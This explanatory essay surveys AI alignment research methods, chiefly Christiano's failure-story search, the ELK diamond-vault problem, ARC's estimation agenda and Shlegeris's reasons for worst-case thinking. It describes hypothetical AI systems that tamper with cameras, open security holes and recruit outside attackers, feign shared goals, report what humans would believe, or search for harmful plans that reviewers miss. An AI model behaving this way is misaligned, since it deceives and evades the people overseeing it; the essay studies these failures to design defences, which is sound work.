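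Its slow version describes AI progress decelerating while underemployment and unstable incomes spread without raising the headline unemployment rate. A government that had planned to act when unemployment rose would not act. The story reveals this problem, but even a perfectly accurate forecast of the unemployment rate would not.

No-regrets actions are easy to choose, however. Plan B in the example does reasonably well in both futures, but a government that chose it would still regret losing 3 points on the mainline. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning, accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which scenarios are more likely. It suggests using scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting. For instance, the department with the retraining scheme could ask a panel how many office jobs will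 be open to people AI has replaced.

A panel can also make forecasts within a scenario. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and how society would change if certain developments took place. Such forecasts preserve some of the order of events that a single median date loses, though a pilot with 18 people provides little evidence about the answers.

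There is little evidence on whether these methods improve decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that government departments have used its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them, which shows that officials like the scenarios but not that their policies got better. The office wrote its five stories without any particular policy in mind, so a policy could do well in all of them because nobody had tried to write a story in which it fails.

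## Christiano's method of seeking a failure story for every proposal

Paul Christiano led a language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He described how he searches for failure stories in *My research methodology* (2021), about eight months before the MIRI conversations.

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano makes a worst-case assumption about these facts rather than trying to estimate them as a forecaster would. He works as if they will turn out as badly as they plausibly could, and looks for a training method that would be safe even then.

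### Proposal, story, revision

Christiano alternates between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. A story counts against the method if it ends in egregious misalignment or if the method is uncompetitive, meaning that it costs so much, or produces such limited systems, that developers would choose a less safe one. Without this second condition, an AI that does nothing would pass the test.

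If Christiano can't find a failure story for a method, he describes the method in more detail, because flaws are hard to find in a vague proposal. If the method is already precise and he still can't find one, it is time to build it and see how it works in practice. If every method he knows has failed, he treats the failure stories as a list of difficulties that a new method must handle.

If Christiano can't think of a new method either, he goes back to the failure stories and fills in their details. Some may contradict themselves or something he knows about the world. He may then add an explicit assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. Soares similarly asked that hopeful stories describe one world in full, and Christiano asks for this kind of detail in both the proposal and the story against it.

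### Three methods and the stories against them

The first method in the essay is a version of training on human feedback. An AI system sees the world through cameras and controls some machinery. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches for the plan whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

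In Christiano's failure story, the predictive model captures more about how the world works than the raters know. Some plans gain influence in ways the model can predict but no person would notice in the video. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction. It searches for the best-looking video, and a fiction can look better than any future that could really happen, so it picks the fiction. For example, Christiano suggests that the system might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

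Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. The timing would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to use human ratings next year. Christiano rejected the method anyway, because he only needed the story to be consistent with what he knew.

In the second method, iterated amplification, developers train AI assistants to help the raters. The assistants can, for instance, point out consequences of a plan that a person would have missed. The raters and assistants then judge the next system together. The hope is that the judges improve as fast as the systems they judge.

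In this failure story, the problem comes from how the system acquired its knowledge. It watched a vast number of videos, while training tried out many possible models of physics and kept a good one. That model makes valuable predictions about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. But finding it took far more work than the system can do while answering a question, and the system can't store all the intermediate results, so nobody can break the discovery into small pieces for assistants to check. Developers fall behind competitors if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, the system may choose a plan in which computers out of view eventually hack the cameras, and neither the people nor their assistants can tell.

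Rohin Shah gave a simpler version in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the essay. A system might learn a language just from a large amount of text, then seek power only when working in that language. If the people and their assistants can't learn the language, they may not notice.

Imitative generalization, the third method, tries to close this gap. Developers search for a model that a person can understand, perhaps with assistants' help, and use to predict the data. They choose one that the person finds plausible and that predicts well, rather than letting training pick any model that predicts the data. The person could then use it to work out whether somebody is hacking the camera.

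As a counterexample, Christiano imagined a system that represents the world as atoms. It can read the contents of a computer directly from its simulation of the atoms, so it predicts the data perfectly without learning how atoms make up a person or a burglary. A model for human use would have to include all the same atomic facts, and anything it added about people and burglaries would make it longer without improving its predictions.

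That extra length lowers the model's Bayesian score, which is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. Under a common rule that favours simple models, each extra bit of description halves the prior. If explaining how atoms make up a burglar takes just 20 bits, the prior falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, while the probability given to the data stays the same. The search therefore ranks the model that leaves burglars out higher.

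Christiano then found that his story was inconsistent. The computer holding the data is part of the simulated world, and no computer can simulate in detail the physics of a situation that includes itself. He could repair the story by having the system reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way. The system could still use concepts that are lower-level than ours, or just simpler and alien, and the developers would have the same difficulty connecting those concepts to anything people care about. He concluded that this failure could probably happen, and went back to improving imitative generalization or replacing it.

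A critic who finds an impossible step in a failure story should therefore ask whether the failure depends on it. Here the atoms only made the story easy to follow, and the method still failed without them. If the failure itself had required a computer to simulate itself, the story would not have refuted the method.

### Why this might be faster than prediction

Christiano admits that his standard is much higher than usual and may be impossible to meet. He thinks his approach could still be easier in some ways than predicting what real systems will do. It is often quicker to think of one story in which a method fails than to work out how it behaves in practice. He can also spend much of his time on simple, extreme cases, since a method that works in the worst case has to handle those too. And he doesn't need to know what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

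Christiano wants to show that there is a proposal that is safe in every plausible world. One commenter recognized his approach from computer science, where programmers use counterexample-guided search to solve problems of this form. Because nobody could check every proposal against every world, the searcher keeps a short list of worlds that have caused failures, finds a proposal that handles all of them, looks for a new world that breaks it, and adds that world to the list.

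The search goes faster when each counterexample rules out more proposals. Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, and each new counterexample rules out half of those remaining. After ten counterexamples, about one proposal is left. If each counterexample ruled out only the proposal it was written for, the searcher might need nearly a thousand. This is a good reason to look, as Christiano habitually does, for stories that rule out a whole family of methods at once, such as his story about off-camera computers.

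Another reader thought the promise of speed was misleading, because a method has to survive every plausible failure story, and finding one story quickly doesn't help with that. The reader also worried that solutions found on toy cases would fail on real ones. Christiano answered that researchers can move quickly until they reach a method for which failure stories are hard to find, and that they were a long way from that point. He said it was an open question how close such a method would be to one that works, but he suspected it would have the right basic shape.

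Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He would also consider the work a success if his failure stories combined into a general account of why the problem can't be solved, since this would reveal the hard cases and any extra assumptions a working method would need. Much of his optimism came from experience with theoretical computer science and mathematics, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. A commenter pointed out that Nancy Lynch, who works on the theory of distributed computing, recommends alternating between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to do it, because either may turn out to be the right direction.

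Christiano's estimate also rests on an intuition that two readers disputed. He had originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure, which people should be able to avoid whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. One reader called this bizarre, arguing that strongly optimizing for almost anything leads to such behaviour by default, and thought it would mislead newcomers about how hard the problem is. Christiano changed the wording but kept the view. He compared egregious misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer now records every keystroke and sends it to a stranger. Careless programming may well allow that, but a programmer should be able to prevent it completely, however compression works. The comparison would be stronger if anyone could already write the safe version for AI, and the critic's complaint was that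 nobody could.

The exchange also showed that Christiano's forecast was much milder than his working assumption, so his failure stories did not describe what he thought most likely. He said the new alignment techniques he hoped for might remove 25–50% of the total risk. More of his disagreement with the pessimists came from thinking it much more likely than they did that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

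### What counts as plausible

Christiano calls a failure story plausible if there is some way to fill in all its details consistent with everything he knows about the world. He treats stories as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, so the bar for a failure story is low.

Shah showed how low the standard for a failure story could be with a general example. Developers train a system for some task but fail to consider a certain circumstance. The system learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one, which then occurs. There is surely some way to fill in the details, so the story would defeat any method. Christiano replied that this was basically where he starts. He would then want to know what about the rule and the circumstance leads the system to kill people. He allows himself to ask for more detail about any part of a story, but only a limited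 number of times, because nobody could specify a billion parameters one by one.

Shah accepted this but said he would have a hard time using the method himself because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgement about when to stop. He meant this as a comment on his own ability, not on the method's quality, but it still matters for anyone who hopes to learn the method. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* makes a related complaint, that Christiano's account describes the loop at a high level but lacks detail about the steps.

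Christiano doesn't follow the rule mechanically. Shah recalled an early objection that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between languages if the people involved knew only one of them, and asked why this hadn't led Christiano to look for another method. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017, though, he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He has to decide whether a failure story calls for repairing the method or replacing it, and he said there is no clean line between the two.

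A reader of the essay proposed five standards that researchers might hold a safety method to, and asked whether Christiano's was the third.

| Standard | Researchers are satisfied when |
|---|---|
| 1. Naive | they can tell a story about how the method works |
| 2. Typical-case | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| 3. Worst-case | they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure |
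| 4. Ordinary paranoia | they have tried hard and can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
| 5. Security mindset | they also have an explicit argument that the method won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The reader expected many AI companies to settle for the first standard and the better ones for the second, and thought that MIRI advocated the fifth. The company with the human raters would meet the first standard by explaining how automated checkers catch faults. To meet the second, its staff would have to look for ways the checkers could fail and conclude that the checkers probably won't. The company would fall short of the third if someone pointed out that checkers built from the same kind of system might miss the same faults, even if everyone thought this unlikely.

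Christiano saw little difference between the third and fourth standards. He thought researchers could start with the most plausible failures and work towards less plausible ones, without drawing a firm line. He regarded the fifth as a later stage of the same process. Researchers who have searched for a long time without finding a failure can ask why failure stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. The scale is useful even to someone who rejects worst-case research, because two people who disagree about whether a method is "safe" may only be using different standards.

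### Imaginary networks and real ones

Christiano's stories feature neural networks that simulate physics or derive conclusions from a list of axioms. He agrees that no real network will learn anything so tidy, but argues that powerful systems will do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He also argues that a safety method that can't handle the simple version is unlikely to handle a complicated one. He knew of no proposal that worked because a network was messy. A larger and messier network is more likely to contain a few parts that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

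He conceded that a method might work on simple cases and fail on complex ones, and said he would then move on to the complex cases. The opposite error seems more serious for him. His procedure rejects a method that fails on an imaginary network, even if it would have worked on every network anyone will train. He replied that no known method relies on messiness, which makes this error less likely, but his reply covers only the proposals people had thought of by 2021. Experiments on trained models can help settle whether a particular failure occurs in practice.

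Christiano wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, because he gave a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even a method that looked very good on paper would need orders of magnitude more practical work than theoretical work. For instance, the theory might show that a safe system costs only a limited amount more than an unsafe one, but developers would need to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. At best, he expected convincing arguments for safety rather than a proof, plus some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. Before anyone used the method where a failure would be catastrophic, he would also want to run the system on inputs chosen by a red team, and to change its training in ways that seem as bad as possible without breaking the argument for safety.

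Christiano cited cryptography as a precedent. Early cryptographers could have described their method as telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. Over time, this developed into precise definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no practical help in learning anything about its contents. He hoped that alignment researchers were similarly working towards a precise problem. But he acknowledged that nobody can fully specify a story about the world, whereas a theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on a certain network of points and lines can specify the network exactly.

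One commenter drew the opposite lesson from cryptography, becoming far more pessimistic because systems with supposedly proven security have turned out to have holes. Christiano thought most of those holes lay outside what the proofs claimed to cover, and that theorists would usually have described such attacks beforehand if asked. In his view, people left the holes open because they didn't care enough about security. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through cases where the analysis was wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted how far the comparison holds, since a cryptographer faces an attacker who already exists, whereas an AI developer is trying not to create one.

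The history of cryptography shows that a field can start with informal stories and end with exact definitions, but it gives no reason to expect this for any particular problem. A proof also protects people only against the attacks it covers. If AI companies treat security as other companies have, a method that is sound on paper may do less good than its inventors hope.

### The diamond in the vault

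In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the loop into a game in the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to construct a counterexample in which the strategy works poorly. *ARC's first technical report* announced the work and presented it as a way to understand the Center's plan for solving alignment in the worst case.

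The game is about one problem that kept arising in Christiano's earlier stories. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. As in the story about human feedback, one model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans by watching the predictions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictive model might represent the theft in its internal calculations, because it needs information about the picture to predict the video, but the people see only a diamond on its pedestal. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to train the system to report what it represents internally.

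The obvious strategy is to add a second model, called a reporter, which reads the predictive model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will answer honestly in other cases. The breaker points out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictive model represents about the world into human terms, while the "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

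*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of a public contest, described this in terms of Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the quantities in someone's model of the world depend on one another. The system has one Bayes net and the person has another. A direct translator maps the system's whole net onto the person's, while a human simulator maps only the observations and infers the rest as the person would. The problem is especially hard when the two nets represent the world in very different terms, as they did in the story about atoms.

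One idea from the contest was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator always says the diamond is there when the video looks normal, while a direct translator sometimes says it is gone. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictive model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video.

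Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 predicted videos appear to show the diamond in place, but in 20 of them a thief has replaced it with a picture. A person who can't tell which videos are fake would give each one a 2% chance of being fake.

| Reporter | Times it says the diamond is gone | Times it is right about this |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 | 20 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 |
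| Human simulator that picks at random | about 20 | about 0.4 |

The third reporter varies its answers as much as the honest one. It also does well on the training cases, because there is only one situation to pick when people are sure of the answer. A developer who rewarded variety could therefore end up with a reporter that raises 20 alarms, almost always about the wrong videos.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 remain unclaimed and no proposal has survived the builder-breaker game. So the Center must have paid for ideas that were valuable but incomplete. The lack of a surviving proposal is only weak evidence that the problem is impossible, since most entrants probably had little time and the Center judged which counterexamples were plausible. But the contest made the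 method easier for outsiders to learn, because anybody with a new idea can now check it against a published list of counterexamples without needing Christiano's intuitions about what might go wrong.

An exact definition could also make ELK less dependent on judgement. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define it with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe, what it decides and what it is rewarded for. A breaker could then, in principle, prove that a strategy fails, just as a theorist can prove that an algorithm is slow on a particular network.

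Experiments have had more success than the game. Longterm Wiki reports that researchers recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers on language models trained to answer untruthfully in some contexts. A team working to the second standard on the reader's scale might find that encouraging. The breaker would ask whether the technique also works on a model whose concepts differ greatly from ours, and nobody has yet built a model that could test this.

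### The Center's work in 2026

The Alignment Research Center has since moved on from ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a newer agenda built around what the Center calls the matching sampling principle. Its author had found that ELK made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director announces a return to the post and describes the plan as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, then using them to detect and correct misalignment.

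*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a fuller account, though it presents only the views of its author, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. The aim is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. Ordinary testing is bad at this because if a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Researchers would instead estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's internal workings, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

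The calculation has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not precisely defined. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, where each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, a total of +40. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, but this assumes that the rest of the numbers are like the ones checked. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats each result as information about that number alone, so it gives 40/2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero.

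Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting assumption is wrong. The Alignment Research Center holds that some structure must then explain the error, and that someone who points it out can improve the estimator. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling when averaged over random networks of that type. The researcher's best example so far concerns the multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network. The algorithm starts with the input distribution, calculates summary statistics such as the mean and variance for the next layer, and carries these forward layer by layer. It beats sampling for most random settings of the network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of work, says that methods which look inside a network had also beaten naive sampling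 in the team's earlier research on rare outputs. In 2026 the Center started another public contest, this time to improve its estimators for random networks.

A random network is an average case, very different from a system that might be hiding something. The Center still wants an estimator that such a system couldn't fool, so its goal remains close to Christiano's, but it no longer requires every step to work in the worst case. For example, it treats the data and the network differently. Researchers can learn from samples how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nothing has shaped those requests to deceive anyone (unless somebody has poisoned the data). But training has shaped the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, so researchers need to inspect its internals more closely.

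Worst-case reasoning also applies to inspecting a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. The Center therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. Whatever the network learns, including scientific facts that no person knows, would then also go into the estimator. In Christiano's original loop, recording structure during training would count as a method revised in response to a failure story.

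The revised method is far from complete. The researcher says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and give it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The part of the agenda closest to ELK aims to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, such as hacked cameras. Nobody has managed to state this part as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

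## When it makes sense to assume the worst

Christiano assumes the worst about neural networks without predicting that it will happen, while other researchers make worst-case assumptions because they expect them to hold. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) lists six reasons for assuming the worst and argues that people often confuse them. Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

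Mary Phuong proposed dividing the subject into two questions. The first is when you should believe that things will go badly because they in fact will. The second is when you should put your effort into futures where things go badly, however likely those futures are.

| Reason | What it implies about probability | What it implies about where to work | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|---|
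| An opponent is searching for the flaw | Even a very rare flaw will probably matter | Leave no flaw the opponent could find | It would be a strange action, but something is selecting for actions like it |
| Most available options are bad | A bad outcome is likely | Make the bad options rarer | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about how common the bad options are |
| People plan too optimistically | Things will go somewhat worse than planned | Leave a margin | Projects like this usually go worse than planners expect |
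| Many small risks add up | Each is unlikely, but one of them may well happen | Fix many small problems | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing |
| You want a general solution | Nothing | Solve the hardest version | A solution to this case should work in easier ones too |
| Effort counts most in certain worlds | Nothing | Work where the outcome is in the balance | It is unlikely, but it is where I can make the most difference |

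Shlegeris gives no answer for optimistic planning, but the answer in the table follows from the reason itself. One reviewer complained that the essay mostly lists things to say when challenged, without showing the underlying differences between the reasons. Another said the essay had convinced them that their thinking on the subject had been muddled. Simple arithmetic makes the differences clearer.

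### When something searches for the flaw

Suppose an AI company asks its system to propose a plan, and ten people review it. One possible plan in a thousand is harmful and would get past them. If the system picked a plan at random, the company would end up with a harmful one 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose the system wants to do harm and can predict what the reviewers will miss. It can examine many plans before proposing one. If it examines *n* plans drawn at random, the chance that it finds a harmful one that would pass is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. This is adversarial selection, in which rare harmful options get chosen because something is searching for them.

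Better reviewing does little to stop a system that searches for harmful plans. If reviewers improve so that only one plan in 10,000, rather than one in 1,000, is harmful and gets past them, a plan chosen at random becomes ten times safer. But a system that can examine 100,000 plans still has a 99.995% chance of finding a harmful one that gets past them. Shlegeris concludes that a company that blocks some but not all of a hostile system's strategies has hardly made progress. Anyone who thinks the danger is far-fetched has to argue that nothing is searching for harmful plans, that none exist, or that they are too hard for the system to find.

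Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* opens with a puzzle that shows why it is easy to misjudge when to assume the worst. The number 82,000 is the smallest number above 1 that is written with only 0s and 1s in each of bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. A mathematician would call it an open problem whether any number above 1 also does this in base 6, while a scientist might say that clearly none does. The scientist is probably right, because if the digits behave as if they were random, the expected number of examples falls by a factor of more than six with each extra digit. But this reasoning assumes that the digits haven't been arranged to produce an exception. Reviewers can't assume that about a plan written by a hostile system.

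### Yudkowsky's security mindset

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about software in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one. Coral adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search, because any process that strongly selects for unusual states can reach ones the programmer never imagined.

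In the essay's terms, a programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. Someone with a security mindset also asks which assumptions the system's safety depends on, and tries to design the system so that it no longer needs them.

Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral asks why he doesn't use seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, seven keys would cut the risk to one in ten million. But a thief who finds a way to read the whole disk gets all seven at once, so the risk is at least the chance of that happening. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but not feasible to reverse. The computer hashes whatever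 the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

Coral would still protect the file in case someone breaks the hash. She wants one defence that should work by itself, with others as backup, and she admits that relying on two true assumptions is better than relying on one false one.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, so that it would not do too much unsupervised thinking if a breakthrough came overnight. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, because developers could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. This should work whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond.

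Yudkowsky makes no claim here about how likely rapid improvement is. He wants a design that works at any speed, so showing that rapid improvement is improbable doesn't rebut his argument. His argument about the kilobyte of input is different, because there he claims that an attacker makes a rare failure likely.

### Most designs are bad, but most bridges stand

A system can also turn out badly without anyone searching for harm, if most of the available options are harmful. Shlegeris's example comes from research on trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some aim. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that there are more ways for training to produce such a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims than one that robustly shares them. As Shlegeris reads this, training isn't aimed at producing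 a harmful model, but it will probably produce one because most of the models it could produce are harmful.

Partial progress helps much more here than against a search. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, and 90 of them are harmful. A new test rules out 80 of the harmful models and none of the harmless ones. Of the 20 that remain, 10 are harmful, so the chance of getting a harmful model falls from 90% to 50%. A hostile system choosing among the same 20 would still pick a harmful one every time.

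Shlegeris missed this distinction. When rare harmful models could get through training, the risk depends on how common they are, since a model that nobody produces can't do anything. Training favours high scores, and a model that deceives its raters may score well, so the result isn't quite a random draw. But that is a reason to think harmful models are more common among the likely results, and a critic can dispute it with evidence about training.

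A commenter on *My research methodology* objected to this kind of counting by comparing AI systems to bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could reliably win money betting that new bridges will stay up, because people don't choose bridge designs at random.

The commenter was drawing on Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. He had explained why in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). One classic argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI with almost any large-scale goal would have reason to seek power. According to the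 commenter, Garfinkel's objection is that this shows at most that a majority of possible AI designs of a certain kind would behave badly, but not that people are likely to build one of them.

The number of possible bad designs matters less when builders are better at telling them from good ones. Suppose that 1,000 bridge designs out of a million would stand, and engineers approve 95% of those. If they also approve one bad design in a million, they will approve about 950 good designs and one bad one, so a bridge built from an approved design chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance of falling. If they instead approve one bad design in a hundred from the same million, they will approve 9,990 bad ones, and the chance rises to about 91%.

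Yudkowsky replied that the comparison only works if somebody can sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over, and that nobody could do this for AI. Another reader asked whether bridges hadn't collapsed quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had seen many designs succeed or fail and developed exact models.

Garfinkel seems right that a count of possible failures doesn't show how often they would happen, so people who say that "most" AI designs are dangerous also have to say something about how developers will choose among designs. Yudkowsky addresses this in his reply, because if nobody can describe a safe design, developers have no reliable way to approve one. But developers can sometimes build something that works before they can explain why it works, so his reply doesn't establish that they will fail. They also have a record with weaker AI systems, though how much we can infer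 from it about dangerous ones is close to the question on which Yudkowsky and Shah had got stuck.

The commenter suggested that a warning about AI needs to identify a specific fault as well as how many designs fail. It is like telling someone that most bridge designs collapse and also that this bridge has a giant crack in one pillar. A colleague who thinks bridges can't fall needs to hear the first part, but the crack is the main reason to worry about this bridge. In AI, the fault might be a particular way in which good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations. A stress-tester who finds one gives the forecaster a specific problem to consider.

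Christiano's confidence came from his feeling that a programmer should be able to prevent such failures, rather than from how well bridges usually hold up. If asked whether a bridge could stand even in the worst case, he would instinctively ask why that should be possible. The bridge comparison therefore supports a milder forecast, but it gives no reason to think worst-case research will succeed.

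### Optimistic plans and many small risks

Ryan Greenblatt, who also commented on Shlegeris's essay, pointed out that people tend to be too optimistic when they plan. This is a forecast based on how similar projects have gone, and it usually supports correcting the estimate rather than assuming the worst. For example, a company whose projects tend to take 50% longer than planned should allow 50% more time, not assume that it will never finish.

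Shlegeris uses the name "Murphyjitsu" for dealing with many weird things that could each go wrong. He doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to join the people who label an AI system's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

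If there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. Preventing any single scenario would lower this by only 0.3 percentage points, but preventing half of them would lower it to 22%. It could therefore make sense to have some people work through the list, as Shlegeris suggests, especially if they find precautions that deal with many scenarios at once. A critic can accept that all 100 scenarios are far-fetched and still support the work, but can also ask to see the whole list, because the 39% depends on a guess about how many scenarios there are and how likely each one is.

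### Choosing the hardest version of a problem

Cryptographers look for ways to communicate privately even when an eavesdropper reads every message, though they need not believe that someone is always listening. Shlegeris imagines a cryptographer defending this assumption to a critic who finds it too pessimistic. The cryptographer replies that the assumption is simple to work with, and that a method that works under it will also work in every milder case. If no method works under it, the cryptographer learns that people will need some other way to keep their messages from being read.

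AI safety researchers make similar assumptions. Many look for safety methods cheap enough for companies to adopt without any agreement between them, although these researchers think some useful cooperation is possible. People designing relaxed adversarial training assume they have no tools for understanding a network's internals, because they want an alternative in case such tools fail. Christiano's search for failure stories has the same justification.

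Researchers can start working this way without a forecast, but they may need one later. Shlegeris answers the charge that his assumptions are far-fetched with a condition: nobody has yet convinced him that they make the problem impossible. If somebody does, he has to drop an assumption, and he would want to drop the one least likely to hold in reality. A general solution can also cost more than a narrow one, and a company deciding whether to pay for it will want to know how often the harder cases occur.

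### Where a little more progress counts

The last of the six reasons concerns how much difference a person can make. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of very capable AI follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If *x* is the amount of progress on safety minus the difficulty of the problem, the chance of survival is

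*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The value of a little more progress is proportional to the slope of this curve, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. An increase of 0.1 in *x* would therefore add about 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance of survival, but only about 0.1 points to a chance of 1% or 99%.

This matters to someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that it is easy, in which case survival is 99% likely, and a 20% chance that it is harder, in which case survival is 50% likely. To compare the two worlds, she multiplies the probability of each by the slope there:

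- easy world: 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008
- harder world: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Progress in the harder world is worth about six times as much to the researcher, although she thinks that world is a quarter as likely. So she may spend her time on scenarios worse than the ones she expects. Shlegeris says many prominent alignment researchers do this, and that the reasoning is common among people who work on catastrophic biological risks.

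The same curve implies that a pessimist should aim his work at a better world than he expects. If he gives an 80% chance to a world where survival is only 1% likely, and a 20% chance to one where it is 50% likely, the same arithmetic favors working on the second. Neither he nor the optimist should aim at the worst world they can imagine, because a little more progress there would achieve almost nothing.

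Yudkowsky described such a curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), where Amber asks Coral to help a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, doesn't see why anyone should worry about people tricking the drones into handing over money. Amber hopes that some advice could raise his chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral says that progress multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. She would rather help a project that starts with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to 47%.

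Shlegeris cites this as the argument for pessimists to work on better-than-expected worlds. But Coral rejects what sounds like a very similar argument from Amber, who suggests assuming Coral is wrong because she can win only if Coral is wrong. Coral says she could perhaps imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption. Doing it more than once would be "sheer madness", because the assumptions would soon leave Amber planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

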